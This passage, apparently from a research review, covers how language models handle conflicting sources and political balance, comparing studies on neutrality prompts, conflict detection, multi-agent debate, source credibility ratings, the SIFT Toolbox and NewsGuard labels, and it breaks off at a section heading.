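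More seriously, the measure can penalise a good report. Liu and colleagues suggest that the detailed rules may have led models to replace one qualified statement with several attributed ones, such as "A reports X; B reports Y". The grader scores each statement separately, and each takes one side. In the congestion example, the model might write that most studies report a fall in traffic and then, as a separate claim, that one study reports no fall. If the grader judges the two claims by what they imply about traffic, nine studies contradict the second. CS-C then rises to 3/5, or 0.60, and CS-R to 0.25, although the new answer tells the reader more than the original did.

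This could explain why Qwen3-32B got worse under the detailed rules. It explains less about the short instruction, which didn't ask for attribution, though any report that puts opposing views in separate sentences could receive the same penalty. The detailed prompt also told models to combine the documents "while minimizing factual conflicts", which could lead a model to leave conflicts out.

Liu and colleagues call the results suggestive rather than conclusive, which seems right because all three models are fairly small, and larger or newer ones may follow such instructions better. Still, about half of the claims in every condition had sources on both sides, so the measurement would have to be far off for these reports to be good. The measure is also useful beyond prompting. Liu and colleagues got better results when they showed a model its own conflicted claims and asked it to answer again.

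### Evidence that instructions do change answers

Other researchers have found large effects from instructions. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the survey mentioned earlier, in which Americans preferred neutral answers to slanted ones. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had people judge the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). When they prompted models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them.

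One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. An Alibaba model argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and people saw its answer as left-leaning. A Google model answered neutrally, giving strong arguments on both sides and noting that the states remain divided. In general, neutral answers were more likely to contain words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful consideration".

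Stray and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with and without detailed instructions for balance. Its ordinary answers got an average approval score of 0.60 from conservatives and 0.72 from liberals, a gap of 12 points. When the researchers told it to use the two-paragraph format described earlier, with a closing sentence on the trade-offs, the gap shrank to 1 point. That instruction is much more specific than "be balanced", because it fixes the number of sides, the space for each and the ending. Readers rarely disliked the resulting answers, but those who did were more likely than critics of the ordinary answers to complain of false both-sidesism.

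Instructions can also push a model far in one direction. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) tested seven leading models with 12 ideological personas, set through the system prompt, and with no persona. It collected 63,700 answers to items from the Political Compass, a popular political quiz. The prompt accounted for roughly 88–93% of the variation in the models' positions on economic and social questions, and the choice of model for less than 3%. These figures depend partly on the design, since very different personas will produce very different answers. But the result shows that models readily change their expressed politics when a prompt gives them a clear target.

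Anthropic's experience seems similar, although its evidence is thinner. The company found that its system prompt can make a substantial difference, but it didn't report scores with and without the prompt. The prompt also goes beyond a general instruction to be balanced, with specific rules on political topics, such as using neutral terms. The model also already has relevant training, as Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) explains, so the same prompt might have less effect on a model without that training.

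### Why both results can hold

Westwood and colleagues asked people whether a whole answer seemed slanted, while Liu and colleagues had a model check whether each claim reflected the disagreement among a given set of documents. So an answer can improve on either measure without improving on the other.

A model might open its answer on the congestion charge by saying that traffic policy is complex and needs careful consideration, then repeat that the charge cut traffic and that buses now run faster. A reader may well find this version more neutral, though it still makes both contested claims without mentioning the studies that contradict them. If the model instead reports flatly that nine of ten studies found a fall in traffic and one did not, its ConflictScore improves, but an opponent of the charge who distrusts the nine may see the answer as biased.

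The subjects differed too. Free Systems describes the survey as using contentious topics with no clear right answer. On such a topic, a model can make its answer fairer by adding the other side's main argument, which it probably knows from training. The reports for ConflictScore answered questions that were often partly factual, and the relevant disagreement was in the documents. To acknowledge it properly, a model had to notice which of its claims a document contradicted and qualify only those.

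Some instructions work much better than others, perhaps because a model can easily check whether it has followed them, as when it is told to write one paragraph for each side or adopt a socialist persona. An instruction to "acknowledge conflicts" sets a goal but gives the model no way to find the conflicts. This explanation is plausible but untested. Testing it would require people to judge the slant of a set of answers and a grader with the source documents to assess the same answers.

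In factual disputes, a more neutral tone is weak evidence that a model has handled its sources well. It could even make matters worse if readers trust the careful wording and check less. Hall warns in Harrison's article that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct, and that neutrality is "not a panacea". The researchers planned to study questions with clear facts next, since people might perceive even a plain statement of fact as bias.

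### Two one-sided answers about traffic

Some one-sided answers contain no obvious error or prejudice that an instruction could tell a model to avoid. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh's guidelines for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, gives the example of a user asking a chatbot for the best way to reduce urban traffic congestion. One possible answer recommends congestion pricing as the most efficient solution, because it cuts peak traffic by 15–25% and raises money for public transport. Another recommends expanding public transport, because it addresses the root cause and serves people at all income levels.

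Helming and Marsh regard both answers as factually defensible, and neither disparages any group. Both would therefore pass a simple check for errors and clear bias, although they point a government towards different policies. They differ because "best" means "most efficient" in one answer and "most equitable" in the other. The user sees no mention of this choice in either answer.

A closer check might find something to question. For instance, the claim that economists agree on congestion pricing needs a source, and in the guidelines' fictional scenes an official sends the 15–25% figure to analysts. But confirming every number would not reveal the choice between efficiency and equity. The examples are illustrations, so they don't show how often real chatbots hide such choices.

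A model told only to be balanced might also fail to say what it takes "best" to mean. It could add to the first answer that some drivers object to the cost and that the effects vary between cities. The answer would sound more careful but still rank the options by efficiency. A more useful instruction would be to state which meaning of "best" the model is using and how the recommendation would change under another reasonable meaning.

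### Which positions count

An instruction to present all sides leaves the model to decide what the sides are. For the congestion charge, the obvious sides are keeping it and scrapping it, which leaves out people who want an exemption for low-paid shift workers. For the broader question about traffic, pricing and public transport are two of many options, and giving just those two equal space would make the answer look complete when it isn't.

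Stray and colleagues did this work beforehand in their study. For each of the 20 issues, they searched past surveys for a standard question that captured the main disagreement, such as whether abortion should be legal, and defined the two sides by people's answers to it. The model then only had to write arguments for and against. An ordinary user's question comes without this preparation.

Telling the model to cover the left and the right would often lead it to identify the wrong sides. Stray and colleagues found that participants' views on many issues didn't fit neatly on a single scale from liberal to conservative, and that views on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to it. A model that assigned each party one position on unions would misdescribe many people in both.

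### How to weigh the sources

The detailed rules in the ConflictScore test required models to attribute information and acknowledge conflicts, but didn't explain how to judge whether a source was reliable. Without that guidance, a rule against definitive claims unless the documents agree can let one bad page prevent a definitive answer. If nine retrieved pages explain how to make pizza and the tenth is the forum joke about glue, a model following the rule might report that sources differ on whether to add glue, when it would do better to ignore the joke.

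Capable models may not supply sensible standards of their own. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared standards devised by AI agents with those of experts at Forum AI. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, were each given a short description of the task and some examples, and built a system for rating the sources in chatbots' answers. The systems were then tested on identifying problematic sources, such as commercial content or state-controlled outlets. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the experts, Claude Code's system scored 0.03 and Codex's scored 0.30. A system built with Claude Code and the experts' standards scored 0.79.

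The comparison favours the last system because Forum AI had refined it against experts' ratings, while the two agents saw no such ratings and had one round of revision. Forum AI also sells this kind of evaluation. So the result doesn't prove that the experts are right about sources or that the agents could not have done better with more help. But it suggests that a model left to choose its own standards may choose standards very different from those its developer has in mind.

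### What kind of conflict it is

Being balanced means different things for different types of conflict. An instruction to hedge suits the sources on fasting and diabetes, which really disagree, but it would do harm with the totals for visitors to the International Space Station, which differ because some are outdated.

The experts whom Goldfarb and colleagues interviewed about neutrality converged on a procedure that begins by classifying the user's request. Each class has its own standard:

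| Request | What neutrality requires |
|---|---|
| Asks the model to argue a position | Carry out the request; refusing to engage is a failure |
| Contains a false premise or pejorative wording | Correct the premise without overcorrecting |
| Asks what someone should do | Present the views in a balanced way without steering the user |

The procedure has separate classes for purely factual and open-ended questions. It also has rules for problems that a pleasant tone can hide. For example, an answer may call an issue "nuanced" only if the issue really is complex, and an answer fails if it treats a weakly supported claim as equal to a strongly supported one.

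These rules are specific enough for people to apply fairly consistently. Two experts independently judged whether answers were neutral, and their agreement score was 0.72 on a similar scale. The rules could still be wrong, and Goldfarb and colleagues accept that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere. But a developer who disagrees with a rule can see it and change it, which is much harder when the only instruction is to be neutral.

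### When to conclude

A general instruction to be balanced also does not specify when a model should stop listing views and state a conclusion. Hall wants models to answer decisively when the evidence is overwhelming, but he writes in his essay for Free Systems that the hard part is getting them to recognise when it is.

Hall's example of failure is from February 2024, when a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Gemini replied that both were bad and that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer. Most cases are less obvious, and Free Systems calls it "enormously difficult" to decide when evidence has settled an empirical question. Hall suggests that developers document when their models default to neutrality and when they assert a conclusion, so that outsiders can at least inspect the choice.

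If nine studies found that traffic fell after the congestion charge and one did not, a model could reasonably say that the charge "almost certainly" worked, that it "probably" did, or that most studies found that it did. It might choose differently if the dissenting study was the largest, or if the same consultancy had written six of the nine. All of these answers are consistent with an instruction to be balanced, as is "studies disagree".

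## Which answering procedures do better than a general instruction?

Several procedures that break the task into steps have done better than a single prompt. A model can name the type of conflict before it answers, check a draft against its sources, or read each document separately and then compare the results. The gains range from less than one percentage point to more than 30. Most procedures cost more to run, some many times more. Nearly all the tests used questions with a known answer.

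### Naming the type of conflict first

Cattan and colleagues tried a two-step procedure on their 458 search queries:

1. The model reads the query, the search results and definitions of the five conflict types, and names the type.
2. It reads the query and results again, along with the type it has just named, and writes an answer with citations.

In the baseline, the model saw only the query and the results. A grader model then judged whether each answer did what that type of conflict requires, such as summarising the debate neutrally when opinions conflict. Its verdicts matched human verdicts 89% of the time on a sample of 100.

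Naming the type first raised the share of suitable answers by about 9 points on average. Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering, show where the improvement came from.

| Conflict type | Baseline | Named the type first | Received the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
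| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Almost all of the gain was on questions with conflicting opinions, where the model gave suitable answers to about 43 more of the 115, compared with about six fewer of the 161 questions without a conflict. That drop could be chance, but a model that looks for disagreement will probably sometimes find it where there is none. If the drop is real, the procedure would do more harm than good once undisputed questions outnumbered disputed ones by about ten to one, which may well be true of ordinary searches. A developer could avoid this by using the procedure only when the search results seem to give different answers.

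The procedure helped even though the best model at naming the type of conflict, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right only 65.3% of the time. Even with the correct label, the model gave unsuitable answers to about a fifth of the questions with outdated or false sources, perhaps because the label doesn't identify which page is wrong.

All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier. The best model in the October 2026 rerun by Khatri and colleagues reached 70%, so this step seems to have improved only modestly. Newer models may also give better answers without it, so it would help less.

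The two-step procedure takes little extra computation, since the model reads the search results twice instead of once. Combining both steps in one prompt takes even less, but it helped less on average. The bigger weakness is that the grader checks the form of an answer, not the weight it gives to the evidence. If nine studies found that a congestion charge cut traffic and one did not, an answer that neutrally reported a disagreement could pass.

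### Checking a draft against its sources

ConflictScore, the measure of unacknowledged conflicts from the previous section, can also serve as feedback. Liu and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models giving false or misleading answers. They used a version with two options per question:

1. The model chooses an option after reading the top ten Google results.
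2. The same model compares its answer with each document and records which ones support or contradict it.
3. If it finds both kinds, it sees the conflicting evidence and answers again. The prompt asks it to consider which sources are most reliable and to put accuracy above agreeing with the majority.

The control answers came from a prompt that told the model to watch for contradictions and choose the most reliable answer, but did not include the check.

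| Model | Plain prompt | Instruction only | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% |

The loop scored 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than the instruction. The published counts imply a test of about 780 questions, so the difference is 6 to 17 answers. That is small, but all four models improved.

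After feedback that sources conflicted, the models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. Gemini's first answers to 221 questions had conflicting sources, and 171 of those answers were right. After feedback, it corrected 37 of the 50 wrong answers and made 5 of the right ones wrong. GPT-4.1 mini did worse, correcting 16 of 43 wrong answers and making 8 of 207 right ones wrong.

One of the spoiled answers concerned whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. The model first chose the correct option, that only importing and selling gum are illegal. After feedback it switched, citing "multiple authoritative documents" that said chewing was illegal too. Liu and colleagues attribute the mistake to a majority of misleading sources that looked authoritative. The prompt had warned against following the majority, so here too an instruction did not prevent the mistake.

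The experiment doesn't show that the conflict information caused the improvement, because the model also got a second attempt at the question with the loop, while in the control it answered only once. The extra attempt might account for some or even most of a two-point gain. In a better control, the model would be asked to reconsider without being told what the conflict was.

The method scales poorly to long answers because it compares every claim with every document. With ten documents, a two-option answer needs ten comparisons, but a report with 20 claims needs 200. Liu and colleagues ran the check on 2,293 test items with Claude Haiku 4.5, which took about ten seconds per item. They suggest checking only the most important claims, or giving the model all the documents at once, though models then tend to overlook contradictions.

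### One advocate for each document

In the chewing-gum case, several pages with the same error outweighed the correct answer. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, propose a procedure in which the number of pages should matter less:

1. A separate copy of the model reads each document and answers from that document alone, acting as its advocate.
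2. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. Each advocate reads the aggregator's text and either keeps or revises its own answer. The debate ends after three rounds, or earlier if no advocate changes its answer.

Suppose someone asks when Michael Jordan was born. One document says 1963, another says 1956, and a third says 1998. The aggregator should notice that the first document is about a basketball player and the second is about a professor, so both years are correct. The advocate for 1998 can't defend its answer, and the aggregator drops that year.

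Wang and colleagues compared the debate with a single prompt containing all the documents. They counted a response as correct only if it included every right answer and none of the planted wrong ones. Each cell below shows accuracy with the single prompt, then with the debate.

| Model | Documents include a false answer | Several answers are valid | Both problems, plus irrelevant pages |
|---|---|---|---|
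| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% → 43.1% | 54.2% → 58.2% | 32.6% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% → 57.7% | 41.2% → 52.7% | 20.6% → 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0% → 38.5% | 51.5% → 63.0% | 25.0% → 28.0% |

The debate always helped, especially when the documents included a false answer. With a single prompt, GPT-4o mini did worse on those questions than with no documents (31.0%). But the gains were only 2 to 6 points in the last column, which is closest to a real search. Even with the debate, every model got about two-thirds or more of the questions in that column wrong.

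Much of the benefit came from reading the documents separately and comparing them once. For Llama, one round with the aggregator reached 37.8% on the questions with a false answer, compared with 43.1% for up to three rounds. A developer who can't run the full debate could therefore get about two-thirds of the gain from one round.

The debate also reduced the effect of repetition. Wang and colleagues took 200 questions with two valid answers and gave one answer up to three supporting documents and the other only one. Accuracy with the single prompt fell by up to 8%, because the model tended to drop the answer with less support, while accuracy with the debate was more stable.

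The debate was less effective against repeated falsehoods. When the researchers added one to three false documents to questions with two valid answers, accuracy with the single prompt fell by 46%. The debate also lost accuracy but remained more accurate than the single prompt. An advocate that reads one false page has little evidence that the page is wrong, because the researchers made these pages by replacing the right answer in a real page with a plausible wrong one. A debate can show that two documents contradict each other, but it adds no evidence about which is right.

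With ten documents, three rounds require up to 33 calls to the model. These calls take less computation than their number suggests, because each advocate reads only one document and the aggregator's text. The procedure also assigns an advocate to every page, however bad, so the aggregator would have to recognise that the forum post about putting glue on pizza is a joke.

### Telling the model who published each page

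A reader who knows the publishers can sometimes settle a conflict that the text alone leaves open. Ge and colleagues therefore added ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check to their CONFACT test. They tried adding the ratings at three points:

- Before ranking, they removed documents from publishers with low credibility.
- During ranking, they scored each paragraph as its relevance plus a weighted credibility score, or s = s_rel + β × s_cred.
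- At the answer stage, they showed the model a description of the publisher next to each paragraph.

| Use of the ratings | Llama 3.1 | Qwen-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Remove unreliable documents | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Add credibility to the ranking | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Describe the publisher at the answer stage | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Removing documents made almost no difference, and changing the ranking made results worse. Ge and colleagues point out that a reliable publisher's page may contain little about the claim, yet displace a more relevant page. Removing a misleading page can also remove the contrast that helps a model recognise misinformation. A single score also leaves out most of the information in a description of a publisher's record.

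Describing the publisher worked best, but it raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points. Mistral's macro-F1 also rose, from 70.8 to 73.1. Macro-F1 corrects for the fact that most of the claims are false, which lets a model raise its accuracy just by rejecting more of them.

Asking Llama for written reasoning improved its accuracy more than adding ratings did, raising it to 77.6% without any information about publishers. But the same request lowered accuracy for Qwen-2 and Mistral, so a developer would need to test it on the model they use.

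Ge and colleagues also tried something close to a one-round debate. The model answered separately from each paragraph and its publisher's description, giving a reason each time, then read all the answers and reasons and made a final decision. Llama's accuracy rose to 76.8%, but Qwen-2's fell to 67.9% and Mistral's to 66.6%, so reading documents separately doesn't reliably help every model. The models in the debate experiment were mostly much larger, which may explain the difference.

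Ratings are also incomplete, because no website has rated every publisher. To fill the gaps, Ge and colleagues had a model search for information about each unrated publisher and write a profile. This adds searches and text to every question, and the profiles showed no clear advantage overall. A model that relies on one rating service also inherits its judgements, and people who think the service is biased will think the answers are biased too.

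### Training on written reasoning

The procedures so far leave the model unchanged. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, instead trained four open models to follow a procedure by themselves. The models learned from 862 examples, each of which worked through the same steps:

1. Label each document as supporting an answer, partially supporting one, or irrelevant, and note its key fact.
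2. Name the conflict type, using the categories from Cattan and colleagues.
3. Write an answer with citations, or decline if the documents don't contain enough evidence.

The clearest improvement was in declining to answer when the documents were inadequate. In a separate set of 736 questions, 128 had documents that could not support an answer. Mishra and colleagues scored each model's refusals from 0 to 1, combining the share of its refusals that were justified with the share of those 128 questions it refused. Untrained models scored at most 0.43, while trained models scored at least 0.82.

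The training also reduced the need for detailed prompts. Trained models scored about the same with a 40-word prompt as with a 1,965-word one, while untrained models did much worse with the short one. This is an advantage over methods that rely on a carefully written prompt, because a developer can't always predict what instructions a model will receive.

But the training didn't make the models consistently better at finding the right answer. Mishra and colleagues tested each of the four models with three prompts, on questions that had a single correct conclusion. Trained models did better than untrained ones in seven of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, about what chance would produce.

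Most of the improvement in refusals came from training on examples of good answers and justified refusals, and the written reasoning added a smaller part. The researchers also trained two models on the final answers alone. With the short prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.02 on refusals before training, 0.80 after training on answers, and 0.93 after training on the reasoning as well.

Giving the trained models the correct conflict type raised the share of suitable behaviour by only about 1 point, compared with about 24 points for the untrained models that Cattan and colleagues tested. Perhaps the trained models had already learned most of what they could get from knowing the conflict type. The measurement is weak, however, because the grader models agreed only moderately with people on this kind of behaviour (a kappa of 0.41).

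Only someone who can modify the model can train it, and training needs labelled examples. Mishra and colleagues used a panel of language models to label more than 10,000 documents, and people checked samples. The trained models' outputs were about 5 to 9 times as long as those of the untrained models, which makes every answer slower and more expensive. The trained models also sometimes refused when they should have answered, at rates of 1% to 12% depending on the model and the source of the questions.

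### Detecting the conflict separately

A developer can also use a small separate program to detect conflicts. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, built one for conflicts between a model's memory and a retrieved document. It relies on encoders, programs that turn sentences into lists of numbers so that similar sentences get similar numbers.

Ordinary encoders don't clearly separate what a sentence is about from what it claims. For example, "Andy Jassy runs Amazon Web Services" and "Matt Garman runs Amazon Web Services" are about the same thing but contradict each other. Ye and colleagues therefore trained two encoders. The first was trained to place a statement close to its paraphrases and contradictions, and far from unrelated statements. The second was trained to place it close only to its paraphrases. If two statements are close together in the first encoder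 but far apart in the second, they probably contradict each other.

The program gives the answering model three numbers: how well the document matches the question's topic, how factually consistent the two are, and how likely the model is to have learned the answer already. It passes them on as a "soft prompt", a short sequence of learned numbers that replaces written instructions. This adds only 0.3% to the number of parameters.

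The program scored 84.3 at detecting conflicts with Llama 3 8B, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines missed conflicts and false alarms. Prompting scored 71.2, and the best rival method scored 79.1. When the researchers added distracting material to 30% of the context, accuracy fell by 7.2 points with the program and 18.4 with prompting. They also report a 29.3-point drop in how often misleading documents overrode the model's knowledge.

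Ye and colleagues also derive a limit on how much harm bad documents can do. Let ρ be the share of retrievals that are bad, α the share of bad ones the detector misses, γ its rate of false alarms, and β the model's error rate after a warning. Then the overall error rate can exceed its baseline by at most

ρα + β[ρ(1 − α) + (1 − ρ)γ].

Suppose that 30% of retrievals are bad, the detector misses 20% of those and gives false alarms on 5% of the good ones, and the model is wrong 10% of the time after a warning. The limit is then 0.06 from missed conflicts plus 0.0275 from errors after warnings, or about 9 percentage points. A detector should therefore mainly avoid misses, even if that means some false alarms. The formula assumes that these rates are the same for every question, which is unlikely, since conflicts on contested topics are probably harder to detect than a wrong name.

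The published formulas are puzzling because, in them, the factual encoder compares the document with the user's question, and a question such as "Who runs Amazon Web Services?" makes no claim that a document could contradict. The detector may rely heavily on the third number, the only one that depends on what the model knows. The detector's training and main test both used simple facts with known answers. Even a perfect detector would only report a conflict, and the model would still have to decide how to handle it.

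### Do the gains carry over to open disputes?

Most of these tests need an agreed answer so that researchers can mark the model right or wrong. TruthfulQA offers two options, CONFACT keeps only claims with a clear verdict, and Wang and colleagues score answers against a fixed list. The exceptions are the questions about conflicting opinions or research in the collections by Cattan and colleagues and by Mishra and colleagues. For those, graders check whether an answer presents the disagreement in the right way, but not whether it describes the strength of the evidence correctly.

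Some of the steps should also work on questions without an agreed answer, because a model can still detect that two documents contradict each other, that they use a word differently, or that one is older. These steps would help with the congestion charge, where studies may define congestion differently. The large improvement on conflicting opinions also suggests that looking for a conflict makes a model less likely to fail to report one.

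Steps that choose a winner are less likely to help. In the debate tests, a document that disagreed with the others was either false or about something else. The model should drop it in the first case and report both answers in the second. The one study that found no fall in traffic fits neither description. It may be an honest result that deserves a mention but less weight than the other nine. A debate might wrongly drop it as an error or present it as an equal alternative. Ratings of publishers would not help much if all ten studies appeared in similar journals.

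None of these procedures has a separate step for judging how much weight a study deserves. Such a step might record what each study measured, how it ruled out other causes, and whether it shared data with another study. This seems a natural addition, but it would be harder to test because experts would first have to agree on the weights.

One example from Liu and colleagues comes close to a good answer. A model had stated that IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, is not fundamentally more secure than IPv4. Five documents contradicted this and one supported it. After feedback, the model described the security advantages that most of the documents mentioned and added the supporting document's point about the risk from poor configuration. This answer reflects the balance of the sources better than the first. But Liu and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their method, and following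 the balance of the sources was also the problem in the chewing gum example.

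## Can tools that show sources and disagreements help readers judge?

Good evidence about a claim helps readers judge it a little better, but weak or irrelevant evidence can make their judgement worse. The usefulness of a tool that sets out a dispute therefore depends on what it shows. A language model, a company that rates publishers, a group of broadcasters, or a crowd of volunteers may choose what to show.

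| Tool | What the reader sees | Who decides its contents |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT Toolbox | Tables of claims, corrections and sources, with credibility ratings | A language model that follows one researcher's rules |
| NewsGuard's labels | A score out of 100 next to each source a chatbot cites | A company's journalists |
| The broadcasters' toolkit | A list of 38 faults to look for in an answer | The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC |
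| Community Notes | A short note under a misleading post on X | Volunteers and AI programs write notes, and volunteers' ratings decide which ones appear |

### Evidence without a verdict

*Fake News and True News Assessment* (2025), by Abayomi Baiyere and colleagues, tested whether people judge news claims better when they see evidence but no verdict. In three online experiments, more than 1,000 Americans judged a total of 22 true and false claims. Some had no help, while others read either a summary from the fact-checking site PolitiFact with its final rating removed or the raw results of a search for the claim.

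A research brief from the Smith School of Business at Queen's University, where Baiyere works, reports that the PolitiFact summaries improved accuracy by six to seven percentage points. For someone judging all 22 claims, that is about one and a half more correct answers. People updated their judgements even when the evidence went against their politics.

In the third experiment, the researchers varied the quality of the evidence. Evidence that bore directly on whether the claim was true helped, but evidence that was irrelevant or only on the same topic could make people worse at recognising true claims. Chatbots that attach a long list of links to an answer risk the same effect, since many of those links may only be on the same topic.

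Some participants first unscrambled words about truth and lies, an exercise meant to put them in a critical frame of mind. Afterwards, raw search results helped them almost as much as the PolitiFact summaries. The school's popular article, *Can This New Way to Fight Misinformation Work?*, says that neither good evidence nor the exercise was enough alone. This seems to be a mistake, because the school's brief and the paper's abstract both say that strong evidence improved judgement generally.

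Reminders to think critically have had smaller effects outside the laboratory. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a trial with 33 million Facebook users in which ads asked people to consider accuracy before sharing. Misinformation sharing fell by 2.6% among users who had shared it before. The researchers measured behaviour for only an hour after the ad, so they could not have seen any lasting effect.

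The six to seven points come from claims that fact-checkers had already settled. PolitiFact's writers presumably chose their evidence to explain a rating, so the summary may have pointed towards the verdict even after the researchers removed the verdict itself. In a live dispute, nobody knows the answer when selecting the evidence. Baiyere and colleagues suggest that a language model could filter search results and show readers only the helpful items. That may work, but whether readers benefit would then depend on the model's choices.

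### The SIFT Toolbox

Mike Caulfield, who has taught people to check claims online for more than a decade, wrote a prompt that gives a model detailed rules for this choice. The prompt builds on SIFT, Caulfield's method for human readers. Northeastern University's *SIFT Verification Method for GenAI Tools* lists the method's four steps: stop before spreading a claim, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace the claim to its original context.

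The prompt Caulfield published in *SIFT Toolbox for Claude Released* makes the model answer in seven parts, always in the same order. The model first lists the facts it has verified, then the errors with their corrections, each with a credibility rating from 1 to 5. It then summarises the corrections, rates the sources, rewrites the original claim accurately, and ends with a verdict and a research tip. It must also say what kind of evidence supports each claim and ask questions suited to that kind of evidence.

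| Kind of evidence | What the model should ask |
|---|---|
| Documents, photos, video | Is this real and unaltered? |
| Personal testimony | Was this person there, and are they reliable? |
| Statistics | Was the method appropriate, and is the sample representative? |
| Expert analysis | Does this person have relevant expertise and a record of care? |
| Reporting | Does the outlet verify what it publishes? |
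| Common knowledge | Do people already agree on this? |

The Toolbox gives models much more specific guidance than an instruction to be balanced. When sources contradict each other, the model should prefer primary sources whose meaning is clear, note which sources are closest in time to the event, consider each source's biases, and state the contradiction. If the evidence is still inconclusive, the model should default to the best-supported position. It should also mark state-controlled media as unreliable on anything that affects the state's national interests.

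A user can also ask for a "sources table", which lists each source's position, its reliability, and how specific its claims are. Typing "another round" makes the model look for one more source that supports the majority view, one that conflicts with it, and one with a completely different answer. This is a good way to find views that the first search missed, but it could also produce false balance. In the congestion example, a search for a second dissenting source might turn up only a blog post, and after a few rounds the table would look more evenly divided than the research is. The reliability column should counteract this if readers look at it and the ratings are sound.

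The ratings may not be sound, because the model assigns them itself, and its answer may not follow the sources it rates highly. Expertise is also hard to judge. One reader of Caulfield's newsletter pointed out that newspapers often quote dermatologists on how sunscreens are made, though formulation scientists know more about it. Caulfield replied that the prompt would get the model to do some of this weighing but was too close to its length limit for more detail.

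Caulfield reports running the prompt on almost 1,000 items and checking every line of output for about 150 of them. Caulfield says the summaries beat the alternatives on accuracy and provenance, but gives no scores. The prompt was also written for Claude 3.7, which newer models have since replaced. The checks covered only the quality of the output, so they don't show whether people who read the tables judge claims better than people who read an ordinary answer.

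The full prompt is about 3,300 words long. Caulfield's *Deep Background GPT Released* offers a free version for ChatGPT of about 1,100 words. Current chatbots also do some of this work without a special prompt. When NPR and NewsGuard tested ChatGPT by asking how many people had signed an online petition for Taiwan's president to resign, it pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

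### Labels for sources

NewsGuard's paid browser extension, which has worked inside ChatGPT and Gemini since May 2026, is a simpler display. In an example from NewsGuard (2026), an answer about Ukrainian border crossings cited TASS, a Russian state news agency. The extension showed TASS's score of 15 out of 100, advised the reader to "proceed with maximum caution", and let the reader see the reasons. Only subscribers see these labels, because the extension adds them, not OpenAI or Google.

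Such labels could supply missing information, since the chatbots in NewsGuard's election audit almost never disclosed that a site was partisan. NewsGuard's announcement offers no evidence that the labels improve readers' judgement, but a related experiment is encouraging. Glauser reports that Cameron Martel and a colleague showed true and false headlines to over 14,000 Americans, half of whom saw fact-checkers' warnings on the false ones. The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Even among people with little trust in fact-checkers, sharing fell by more than 16%. This is some evidence against the common worry, repeated in the Smith School article, that warnings make people cling to false beliefs.

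However, those warnings applied to individual false headlines. NewsGuard scores whole outlets, and a low-scoring outlet can still be right about a particular border crossing. A reader who relies on the score alone will sometimes reject a true claim.

People also dispute the scores themselves. Sibarium (2026), in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, written for the conservative Washington Free Beacon, objects that NewsGuard rates China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, more than twice as high as the American channel Newsmax. A single score out of 100 is a poor guide here because China Daily might report an export figure accurately and still be a bad source on Taiwan. The SIFT Toolbox's rule on state media accounts for this difference.

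Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has said that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. NewsGuard replied in a January 2026 filing that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC. Neither side's examples prove much, because anyone can find a pair of outlets that suits their case. A better test would have people with different political views check random samples of stories from many outlets, without knowing NewsGuard's scores.

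The dispute has also reached the courts. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records in May 2025 and approved an advertising merger on terms that effectively stopped the merged company from using the ratings. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, calling this retaliation for its journalism. The FTC dropped its demand in April, and a judge refused to block the merger condition because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) reports that appeal judges heard the case in October. The case concerns free speech and the government's powers, so a ruling is unlikely to address whether the ratings are accurate.

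Disputed ratings do more damage when readers can't see them. A reader who distrusts NewsGuard can ignore a label and still read the source. But Sibarium notes that NewsGuard has offered its data to AI companies for training since 2023. In June 2026, NewsGuard also launched its own chatbot, which draws only on 12,000 publishers that NewsGuard considers reliable. Its readers would have no easy way to tell which views the filter had excluded.

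### The broadcasters' checklist

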